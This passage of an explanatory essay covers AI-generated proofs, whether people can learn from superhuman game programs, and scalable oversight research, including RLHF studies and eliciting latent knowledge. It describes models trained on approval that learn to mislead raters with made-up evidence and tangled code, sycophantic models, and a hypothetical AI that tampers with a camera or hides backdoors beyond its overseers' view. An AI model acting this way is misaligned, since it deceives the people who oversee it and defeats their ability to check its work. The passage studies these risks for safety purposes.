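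Sometimes the code proves something other than the paper's main theorem. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, an event now known as the "Mathocalypse", according to *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026). Xena reports that 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, and that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader could easily assume that "checked in Lean" applied to the main theorem.

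The Riemann release avoided this problem because it included no written argument. The problem returns with every guide that people write with AI help, including Rubinstein's. A reader of such a guide may learn an argument that no checker has verified, and trust it because a checker accepted a different one.

### Whether an unread proof is a proof

Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede, who write about the philosophy of mathematics, think that such results fall short of what mathematicians mean by a proof. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) distinguishes a logical proof, which a machine can check without understanding anything, from an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can grasp, share and use. Nobody used to be able to write an enormously complicated logical proof without having the ideas first, but AI can now produce the first kind of proof without the second. De Toffoli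 and Duede compare OpenAI's "yes" on Navier–Stokes to the answer "42", which the computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* gives to the question of life, the universe and everything.

After Alpöge's release, De Toffoli and Duede added an argument about trust in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They write that proofs are special because they give people a reason to believe something without taking anybody's word for it. In principle, a reader can go through the proof alone. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that in practice mathematicians constantly rely on results from outside their own field that they haven't checked. Anyone with a large enough computer can also check the Riemann proof, but they would be relying on the hardware and the kernel instead of their own understanding.

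Readable proofs can also be wrong. On the same day as Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. Torres reports that within about eight hours, several people had used AI models to find problems in it. The 17 million lines that nobody had read were much better evidence for the hypothesis than Masullo's draft.

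On the day of the release, Aaronson was willing to bet that the Lean proof would stand. Several AI results without a Lean certificate had needed to be retracted by then, but none with one had. He knew that Lean had bugs and thought a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit them, but he saw no sign that one had. He also expected mathematicians to be dissatisfied until they could "explain and distill and reconstruct the ideas for themselves", which would probably take years. So Aaronson and the two philosophers largely agree about what is missing, but they differ over whether to say in the meantime that the hypothesis has been proved.

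I think a proof that no one can read can still be useful, because many uses of a theorem require only that it be true. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller devised a fast test for whether a number is prime, but could guarantee its answers only by assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis. A computer-checked proof of the hypothesis would secure that guarantee, and programmers could rely on the test without understanding the proof. But someone who wants to adapt the proof to a new problem has to know which parts of the argument would still hold, and a proof checker can only show whether a finished attempt works.

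Philosophers had a similar dispute over the four-colour theorem. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, which Kempe had failed to prove a century earlier. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, which a computer took more than 1,000 hours to check. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that no mathematician could survey the whole proof. He argued that people who accepted it were relying on something like an experiment with a machine, and had changed what they meant by a proof.

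Mathematicians have since formalised the four-colour theorem, which removes most worries about mistakes in the original programs. But Appel and Haken could always explain their strategy and why those cases were enough, and the computer only did the part that was too long for people. Mathematicians have better grounds for trusting the machine with the Riemann proof than Tymoczko's contemporaries had with the four-colour proof, but they understood much less of the argument at the start.

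### Claims that nobody can state exactly

Everyone agreed on the statement of the Riemann hypothesis long before Claude proved it. Such agreement is harder to reach elsewhere, even within mathematics. Xena's example is the Hodge conjecture, which takes more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib to state. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions. By far the strongest evidence that they are right is that an AI system proved the theorem, since a mistake in the list would probably have made the theorem false.

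Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI (quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). If he is right, AI will improve quickly at many tasks outside mathematics. But people will still have to decide what to test. For a safety claim, the evidence that reassured Buzzard supports the opposite conclusion, because the claim becomes easier to prove if someone accidentally leaves a danger out of the statement.

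Suppose a hospital wants software for a painkiller pump, along with a proof that no patient can get too much. An engineer makes this requirement precise by setting a maximum dose per hour and asking for a proof that the pump never exceeds it between being switched on and switched off. An AI system writes the software and the proof, and every checker accepts the proof. But nurses sometimes restart a pump, and the engineer's statement doesn't cover restarts. If restarting resets the hourly total, the pump can deliver the maximum dose twice within an hour without contradicting the theorem.

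## Whether people can learn what superhuman systems know

An engineer who knew how the pump's software kept its hourly total would probably have asked about restarts. A proof can't replace that kind of knowledge, so overseers would be much better off if they could learn what a stronger system knows. People have tried this longest in board games, where machines passed the best humans years ago and anyone can see who won.

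### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, played the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul. Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo put a black stone in a largely open area on the right side. One commentator admitted thinking it was a mistake. Fan Hui, the European champion, who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo the previous October, said it was not a human move, then began calling it beautiful. AlphaGo had learned partly from human games, so it could estimate how likely a person was to play there. Its estimate was 1 in 10,000, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*.

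The move was a shoulder hit, which presses an opponent's stone down towards the edge of the board. AlphaGo played it on the fifth line from the edge instead of the usual fourth, which let Lee take secure territory along the side. By traditional standards, this gave up too much. Professionals later explained that the stone made up for the lost territory by strengthening AlphaGo's influence over the centre and working together with its stones elsewhere. Google Arts & Culture quotes a later judgement that it was the critical move of the game.

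This explanation uses ideas that Go players already had, such as territory and influence. As with the gravitational-wave detector design, experts would have rejected the move in advance but could teach it afterwards. But people can easily find a plausible explanation for a move once they know it won. It would be better evidence of learning if players chose better moves in positions nobody had shown them.

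### Human Go after AlphaGo

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, looked for this evidence in more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. For each position, they had KataGo, a superhuman Go program, choose a move and estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the human's. They scored the human move as 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If the human move left a 47 per cent chance of winning and KataGo's left 50 per cent, the human move scored 97.

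The average quality of players' moves barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. In each game, the researchers identified the first move that made the sequence unlike any in earlier games. Players also began making these novel moves sooner in the game. Before superhuman programs appeared, novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which nearly closed the gap.

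The researchers tested whether players had merely memorised the programs' moves. When they removed the roughly 40 per cent of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, the rest still showed the improvement. The improvement also appeared in moves 21 to 50, even though 99 per cent of games are unique by move 21, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's choices. The rise in novelty hardly changed when the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the earlier records.

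A comparison of play before and after 2016 can't show by itself that AI caused the change. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment in which Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did. Together these results make rote copying an unlikely explanation. They are weaker evidence that players understand what they learned, because a player can pick up a good rule of thumb from a program without knowing why it works.

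Players' style changed less than the talk of alien moves suggests. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) examined the first two moves of 118,348 games played since 1600. The mix of openings changed unusually fast around 2018, but the pace returned to its pre-AlphaGo level within a few years. No new families of openings appeared, whereas players in the early 1930s had invented many. The two studies are compatible, since players could open in familiar ways and still play the next fifty moves better.

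People also remain far behind after a decade of study. Beheim reports that no human has exceeded 3,900 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. A person rated 1,285 points below an opponent should expect to win about one game in 1,600. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026, with a two-stone handicap in his favor in each game. The handicap was worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds for each move, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). In the second game, Shin planned to shrink the open part of the board early and protect that lead. Strong players avoid complicated fights with KataGo because they assume that if it starts one, it has already found a way to win.

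Another leading professional told MIT Technology Review that AI seems to be "thinking in a higher dimension" (quoted in towforce, 2026, *Article*). Go programs show winning chances and sample continuations but not the reasons behind them, so players have to work those out themselves.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knew

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find chess ideas directly inside a program and teach them to people. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. A neural network guides its search through possible continuations and turns each position into a long list of numbers, *z*. The researchers represented a concept as a list of weights, *v*. Multiplying each number in *z* by its weight in *v* and adding up the results gives a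 score, *v*·*z*, for how strongly the concept is present.

To find the weights, they compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with worse ones from its search. They looked for weights that gave the chosen continuation a higher score at every step, or a lower one if the plan was to prevent something. Of these, they picked the weights with the smallest total size, which leaves most at zero and keeps the concept simple. They used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, so the concepts were probably learned late in training.

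Most of the candidate concepts were not useful for teaching people. Some described ideas that players already had, and others applied to only one position. The researchers therefore tested whether each concept could be taught to another program. They took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions, tested it on the others, and compared the results with those from training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

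They then tested whether the surviving concepts were new. They tried to reconstruct each one from the patterns that human games produce in AlphaZero's network, and again from the patterns that AlphaZero's own games produce. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the closer match. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2 per cent of candidates survived both stages.

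Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of these concepts. Each received three or four concepts, with about four puzzles for each. They first attempted the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

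| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero moved it to g5 first, to provoke Black into attacking it with a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. A few moves later AlphaZero gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight and still had the better position, because the pawn's advance had weakened the defence of Black's king. If the pawn had not advanced, White would have been losing, and a person who sees this understands the plan.

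It is less clear that anyone understood the *concept*. Schut and colleagues could describe each plan, but they concede that it isn't obvious what this position has in common with others illustrating the same concept. The grandmaster who studied the concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward, and may have developed a feel for such positions that neither the player nor the researchers could put into words.

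The study is also very small. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. But given those rises and falls, the standard error must be at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. Even then, a gain of this size would be fairly unlikely by chance. But the study had no comparison group, so the players may have improved simply because they started looking for stranger moves after seeing AlphaZero's solutions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think players of this standard already look for such moves.

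How the study selected its concepts matters more for oversight. It showed the grandmasters only concepts that another program had already learned from a handful of examples, so it shows that some machine knowledge can be taught, but not how much. Evidence from inside chess networks is mixed. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong matches between AlphaZero's internal representations and human chess concepts. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. The network's early layers represented ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in the deeper layers, which contribute most to its playing strength.

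### Lessons that spread and lessons that don't

Knowledge that a few experts learn from a machine may disappear unless they can pass it on. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, tested this with 1,155 people and an invented puzzle. Participants chose ten moves through a network, and each link they followed added or subtracted points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each. People rarely found it because they dislike losses, but a program found it in under five minutes by practising on 1,000 networks.

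The researchers ran 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the groups, programs took three of the eight places in the first generation. Players in later generations could see the previous generation's scores, choose one player to learn from and watch that player's moves. Of the 600 people in groups without programs, only one discovered the strategy. In nine of the 15 groups that started with programs, people were still using it in the last generation, and in the other six it died out. In each later generation of those 15 groups, about 30 to 50 per cent of players could state the strategy in writing.

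Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that people can adopt a machine's discovery if they would be unlikely to make it themselves, can learn it and pass it on, and can see that it works better. The strategy in their study can be stated in one sentence, and every player could see the scores. Outside games, overseers often have no such scores or, as with the land tax, would have to wait years for them.

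The researchers' example of superhuman knowledge that people have not learned is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. It does this far better than any person, but biologists have not gained new intuitions about folding from it as Go players have about openings. The forum post *what was so great about move 37* points out that nobody has spent a lifetime training to predict protein shapes, as Lee Sedol did with Go, and suggests that people who did might be able to compete. Biologists may therefore lack these intuitions only because hardly anyone has tried to develop them, and they have little reason to try when they can get the answer from the program.

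### Whether anything is closed to people

These experiments can't show whether some knowledge is permanently out of reach, since any particular failure might be due to the teaching. The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that no such knowledge exists. He calls people universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. He compares them to computers, which can run any program if they can perform a few basic operations and have enough time and memory. A better computer is only faster or larger. In Deutsch's view, minds that can create explanations also differ only in speed and memory, and people can make up for their limits in both with paper and computers.

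The philosopher Colin McGinn takes the opposite view in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to something if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that thing. Monkeys can understand things that rats cannot, and people can understand things that monkeys cannot. Since the human mind is also a product of evolution, McGinn sees no reason to expect it to understand everything. He thinks consciousness has a natural explanation that people cannot understand.

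Yudkowsky compares a medieval observer who encounters an air conditioner with a chimpanzee who does. The observer could have understood the machine after some lessons in physics, but no lesson would be enough for the chimpanzee. The question is whether people faced with a superintelligence would be more like the observer or the chimpanzee.

Deutsch answers that chimpanzees fall short of a threshold that people have crossed. Number systems have such a threshold. Once a digit's value depends on its position, the digits 0 to 9 can represent every whole number, and no later invention could extend that range. If explanation has a threshold like this, we can't infer what lies above people from the differences between rats, monkeys and people. But mathematicians can prove that ten digits are enough for every whole number, and nobody has a comparable proof about explanation. Deutsch says that nobody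 yet understands how people create explanations. His view remains a conjecture, supported by the history of science, in which people have come to understand a great deal that once looked hopeless.

Deutsch's conjecture that people can grasp every explanation also covers only things that have an explanation. Programmers have worked out the result of perfect play for every chess position with up to seven pieces. In some of these positions, one side can force a win that takes more than 500 moves, and grandmasters can make little sense of most of those moves. Such a win may have no general idea behind it, only an enormous number of particular facts about which moves fail. Even if Deutsch is right, a superhuman system could depend on facts like these.

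### Following every step with pencil and paper

A person who worked through Deep Blue's calculations by hand would find its moves without learning why they were good. The same is true of newer programs. Suppose a language model performs 100 billion multiplications to produce one word. A person doing one multiplication a second without rest would need about 3,200 years to work out that word and would learn very little else.

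In the bishop puzzle, someone who carries out AlphaZero's calculations correctly will arrive at the move to g5. If the black pawn is then placed on a different square, they must start again, because their written work doesn't show whether the change matters. The grandmaster who knows what the pawn is for can see at once that the queen sacrifice no longer works. To predict how a result would change without repeating the whole calculation, people need to understand the reasons for it, not just be able to follow each step.

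Yudkowsky likewise thinks that people who can only follow a mind's workings by rote understand it in just a trivial sense. This weakens the analogy with computers, because universality guarantees only that a person with enough paper can run any program, which is less than being able to explain it. Help from computers doesn't automatically solve this problem, because a person who leaves the part that requires understanding to a computer still has to find out whether to trust it.

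### Understanding that comes too late

Even if Deutsch is right, an overseer has to understand in time, and the time needed varies widely. Tao explained most of the Jacobian counterexample within about a day, the team behind the detector design needed months, and Aaronson expects the work on the Riemann proof to take years. In Go, *Computers and chess masters* reports that professionals' decisions stopped improving less than two years after a strong free program appeared.

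Machines can improve faster than people learn from them. In 2017 a version of AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, 3–0. He concluded that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts that a few months later AlphaGo Zero beat that version by 89 games to 11. Anyone studying the earlier version was by then learning from an outdated system. This does little harm in a game, since the old lessons still improve people's play. But by the time an overseer understands how one AI system plans, they may have to approve the actions of a successor that plans differently.

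Suppose an AI system that monitors a dam advises the engineers to open the gates tonight, which will flood several farms. It has inferred from faint vibrations that the wall is about to fail, using physics that the engineers have never seen and would need ten years to learn. They have to decide tonight using what they already know, such as how often the system has been right before and how much damage would result from wrongly opening the gates or wrongly keeping them shut. Being able to learn the physics eventually doesn't help them make this decision, so they are in the same position as if they could never learn it.

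The ten years of study would come too late to help the farms or the people living below the dam, but would still be worthwhile if other dams had the same weakness, or if the engineers could use what they learned to correct the system.

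## Training an AI on judgements that people get wrong

To correct the system that monitors the dam, the engineers would have to tell it which of its warnings were good. If they judged by the physics they knew, they would mark down a warning based on vibrations they couldn't interpret, even if the wall had been about to fail. This would teach the system to stop giving such warnings.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training a model on people's ratings, a second model called the reward model predicts the ratings. When people can't assess the answers, the effect of this training depends on whether their errors are random or favour one kind of answer. Suppose raters compare 10,000 pairs of answers to questions beyond their knowledge, and the wrong answer in each pair sounds more confident. If they choose at random, they pick the confident answer about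 5,000 times, and the reward model learns nothing about confidence. If they slightly favour the confident answer and pick it 6,000 times, the reward model learns to score confidence highly, and the model in training learns to sound sure whether or not it is right.

*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's rating data in which people tended to prefer answers that matched the user's existing beliefs. Training on such preferences sometimes made models agree with users at the expense of the truth. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering to be reliable.

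### Why ratings may fail for superhuman systems

People soon noticed that GPT-4o was flattering them, but they might not notice a fault in work they can't follow. *Superalignment*, an essay in *Situational Awareness* by a former member of OpenAI's alignment staff, describes a hypothetical AI system that writes a million lines of code in a programming language it has invented. A rater couldn't tell whether the code contained a hidden way in for attackers, so developers couldn't reward safe code or penalise dangerous code. Pay for competent raters had already risen from a few dollars to about $100 an hour for the hardest questions, and the essay predicts that soon even the best experts won't be good enough.

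*Research Superalignment Should Advance Now with Alternating Competence and Conformity Optimization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2025) adds that people can't predict which situations a superhuman system will face, so they don't know which situations to collect ratings about. It gives the example of a mediocre mathematician who can't supervise an AI that claims a novel proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude wrote their 2026 proof in Lean, so a computer could check it, but no similar program can check whether an AI system behaved well in a situation nobody foresaw.

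Ratings would become less useful gradually. Situational Awareness accepts that experts who spend a long time on each answer could still reject a lot of bad behaviour from a system somewhat more capable than they are, because judging an answer is easier than producing one. But GPT-2, a much weaker early language model, could not reliably catch GPT-4 misbehaving, even though judging is the easier task. Ratings therefore remain useful only while the gap in capability is small enough, and that gap may widen faster than developers can find a replacement for ratings.

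### Readers and programmers as judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot. It used two tasks with known answers to compare what people approved with what was correct.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. In the programming task, a model wrote short programs. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed them all. In a pilot study, people had checked such programs with only two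 or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

They then hired 35 experienced readers and ten students who could program to judge the answers. The readers had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run the code. For each task, the judges assessed answers to 250 questions from before and after training, without knowing which were which, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

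| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, if at all. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that with the general reward model, correctness fell by 1.8 points while approval rose by 9.4. The judges' effort didn't drop, since readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests.

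The wrong answers were more persuasive after training. Before it, a model might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other, which readers easily noticed. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence was more convincing. Programs became more tangled, so the students relied more on running tests. In one case, a later program passed every test the student thought of but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The earlier version had passed 58.3 per cent of the full set but often failed the student's first test. When the researchers instead rewarded models for being correct, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than this kind of training in general.

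### A disputed result

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to build on this experiment but came to doubt it. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the code cut every story to 482 tokens before passing it to the model. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened stories and judged that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions were no longer answerable. The reward model received none of the story. When they reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time. Because the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, it could raise its score only by being persuasive.

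They then gave both models the full story, used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas it had not improved with the original setup. The reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy.

This is strong evidence that we can infer little about ordinary RLHF from the original numbers, but it doesn't fully explain them. When Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and brought back the shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward still didn't rise at the expense of accuracy, so missing text can't be the whole cause. They reran only the reading task with the general reward model and didn't repeat the study with human judges. In the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problems and limited program length, which may have encouraged denser programs, but nobody has measured how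 much this mattered.

Wen's team told the critics that they left the information out deliberately, because real raters can't read everything either. This explanation isn't in the paper, and it accounts only for what the reward model was missing. For superhuman systems, the important case is when the model has the facts and the judge doesn't. Neither had them in the original reading task, and both had them in the corrected version. The programming task is closer to that case, because the model could read most problems in full while the reward depended on two easy tests.

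Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them. They say this has already happened in commercial products, but through training on users' feedback rather than paid annotators' ratings. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a milder version of the problem. RLHF greatly increased the share of a model's answers that received the top rating, to more than 80 per cent. In a test called Marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unsupported claims and true statements chosen to mislead.

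### The vault and its camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, had already described a case in which the model has information that its judges lack. In the example, a vault protects a diamond and has so many locks, sensors and moving parts that only an AI system can operate it. People can watch the diamond through a camera.

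The system contains a predictor, which takes a possible plan (a sequence of actions) and forecasts what the camera will show. People rate these forecasts, and the system carries out a plan whose forecast looks good. Many plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. The forecasts look identical to people whether the diamond stays in place, a thief takes it and leaves a fake, or someone tampers with the camera so it keeps showing a diamond.

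If a thief is going to tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond, and the predictor correctly forecasts that image, its calculations must somehow represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge, and the problem is how to extract it. Their simplest proposal is to add a reporter, a part of the network that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train the reporter on simple cases where they are confident of the answer, hoping it will also answer truthfully in cases they can't follow.

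Training could produce either of two reporters. The truthful one translates what the predictor has worked out into human terms. For example, the predictor might keep track of what is at every point in space, and the reporter would find the point where the diamond is and check whether it lies inside the vault. The other reporter, the imitator, works out what a person watching the video would believe and says that. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* contrasts their answers:

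| Camera shows | What has happened | Truthful reporter: is the diamond there? | Imitator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diamond | The diamond is safe | Yes | Yes |
| A diamond | Someone has taken it and faked the picture | No | Yes |

### Why mistakes favour the imitator

Suppose people label 1,000 training questions and get 30 wrong because a clever fake fools them. The truthful reporter matches their labels on 970 questions, while the imitator repeats their 30 mistakes and matches all 1,000. Training favours the imitator because it matches more labels.

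The imitator gets this advantage only from mistakes it can predict. If ten of the 30 mistakes were random slips, such as pressing the wrong key, the imitator would fail to match those labels, like the truthful reporter, but it would still match more labels overall.

| Labels (invented numbers) | Truthful reporter matches | Imitator matches |
|---|---|---|
| 30 predictable mistakes | 970 | 1,000 |
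| 20 predictable mistakes, 10 random slips | 970 | 990 |
| No mistakes | 1,000 | 1,000 |

More careful labelling reduces the imitator's advantage over the truthful reporter, but at best the two score equally, and developers then can't tell from the labels which one they have. If the system later encounters 200 cases of tampering that the predictor can detect but people can't, the truthful reporter will get all 200 right and the imitator will get all 200 wrong.

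When the labels fit both a reporter that tells the truth and one that predicts what people would say, the result depends on which one training finds more easily. Christiano and colleagues think it might be the truthful one, since the predictor has already worked out what is happening and translating that may be the most natural way to answer. But *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* points out that a system that understands the world already has a model of people, which training could quickly adapt to predict their answers.

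Even without such a model, imitation could be simpler. Christiano and colleagues give an example based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. People in the example can't see individual cells, only how many are alive in each large block, and they describe the changing counts as objects that move in familiar ways. A truthful reporter needs the exact pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object, while an imitator needs only people's rules of thumb, such as "this kind of object moves diagonally". If an object contains a million cells, its exact pattern may take far longer to describe than the rule.

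One idea for breaking the tie was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since the truthful reporter distinguishes situations that look the same to people. But a reporter could also get that reward by answering at random. The Center's researchers test ideas by having one person propose a training scheme and another look for any plausible case where it would fail. A scheme that fails this test might still work in practice. The Center sets this high standard because it fears that a method that works for human-level AI could stop working soon after AI passes that level, leaving too little time to develop another.

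Christiano and colleagues are more optimistic about mistakes in the labels than about the tie. They suggest penalising the reporter only when a person is confident that it is wrong, having another AI system point out how the person might be mistaken, and rechecking the few labels that most influence the reporter. Suppose this removes 100 doubtful questions from the original 1,000, including 28 of the 30 mistakes. The truthful reporter then matches 898 of the remaining 900 labels and the imitator matches all 900. The imitator's lead is small enough that something else in the training could overcome it by favouring truthfulness, but nobody has yet found anything that reliably favours truthfulness.

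### Tampering that people can't recognise

Developers could also get better labels from somebody who knows what happened. Suppose a person operates the vault and tries to fool the people watching. People could find 100 weaknesses in the camera if they looked hard enough. The operator exploits one of them, while a watcher thinks of only three others and sees nothing wrong. If the operator supplies the label, an AI that imitates the watcher will predict the label incorrectly.

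But training might then produce an imitator that checks for all 100 weaknesses before answering. It would do as well as the truthful reporter until a superhuman system exploited a 101st. Christiano and colleagues suggest that such a system could corrupt the camera's memory through some property of transistors that people don't know about, under conditions that look harmless. Christiano later described this as tampering that people couldn't recognise however long they studied the plan. More time helps them check the weaknesses they could think of, but this one depends on physics they don't know, so no label in the training data would penalise a reporter for missing it.

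### When science is too slow

People could try to learn the missing physics with the help of AI assistants. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that the assistants are honest and do science much faster than people. The system that runs the vault might still use physics that neither people nor their assistants have discovered, because it learned by a different method. Scientists, whether human or AI, have to find an explanation, while training adjusts billions of numbers in whatever direction improves the predictions, and none of these adjustments has to correspond to an idea that anyone could state.

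Finding explanations as well as answers may take far more computing power. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold with a system that could also explain why each protein folds as it does. If the system that explains needed ten times as much computing power, a company that insisted on explanations could fall far behind one that didn't. The researchers therefore look for a solution that needs only slightly more computing power than building the system without it.

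Nobody knows whether explanations would take that much to produce. In the Go and chess studies, people learned useful lessons from programs that had never been trained to explain themselves, but only years after the programs had surpassed people. During a delay like that, an AI system could tamper with the vault using knowledge that people didn't yet have.

### Harms that stay invisible for years

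People could open the vault and look for the diamond, but some harms can't be checked until much later. Suppose a system gives advice whose bad effects take ten years to appear, and its developers update it every month using new ratings. By the time the harm appears, they will have rewarded that kind of advice 120 times. Christiano expects competition to push people towards a bad outcome unless somebody builds AI that understands people's preferences about such harms.

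Waiting doesn't help if the harm also changes the people who judge it. In one of the Center's examples, an advertiser who wants as many paperclips as possible carefully chooses a ten-second advertisement. Five years later, a viewer has decided that paperclips are wonderful and spends all day making them. The viewer would rate this outcome very highly. A truthful reporter wouldn't solve this, since it could accurately report that the viewer was alive, free and happy.

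Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing this with what would have happened if the viewer had seen other advertisements that seemed equally harmless in advance. If in almost all of those cases the viewer would think a life of making paperclips was pretty bad, the real outcome looks suspicious, even if nobody understands how the advertisement worked. They say this idea needs much more work. It also requires the AI system to predict many futures that never happen.

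### Students who outdo their teachers

An AI doesn't always learn exactly what its trainers reward. Situational Awareness notes that when developers rate a model's behaviour only in English, the model also tends to behave well in French. It also suggests that a superhuman model that breaks the law will probably have a clear internal concept of lawbreaking. People would then only need to get the model to use what it knows, not teach it the law. Ratings of simple cases might be enough to make it honest in cases people can't judge.

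Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea at OpenAI by using a weak model in place of people. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of which it got wrong. Then they trained a much larger model on those labels. They also trained the larger model separately on the correct answers, to estimate the best it could do. They used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took roughly ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest.

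They measured success by the performance gap recovered, which is how much of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the strong model's best the student closes when it learns only from the teacher's labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60 per cent of questions right, and the student gets 75 per cent after learning from the teacher but would get 90 per cent after learning from correct answers. The student has then recovered (75 − 60)/(90 − 60), or 50 per cent, of the gap. A score of zero means the student did no better than its teacher, and 100 per cent means it did as well as it would have with correct answers.

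| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Effect of the best method |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | More than 20%, and often above 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80%, even with the weakest teacher and strongest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, up to 40% or more when the gap was small | Better results, especially for larger students |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Roughly 10 to 20 points more |

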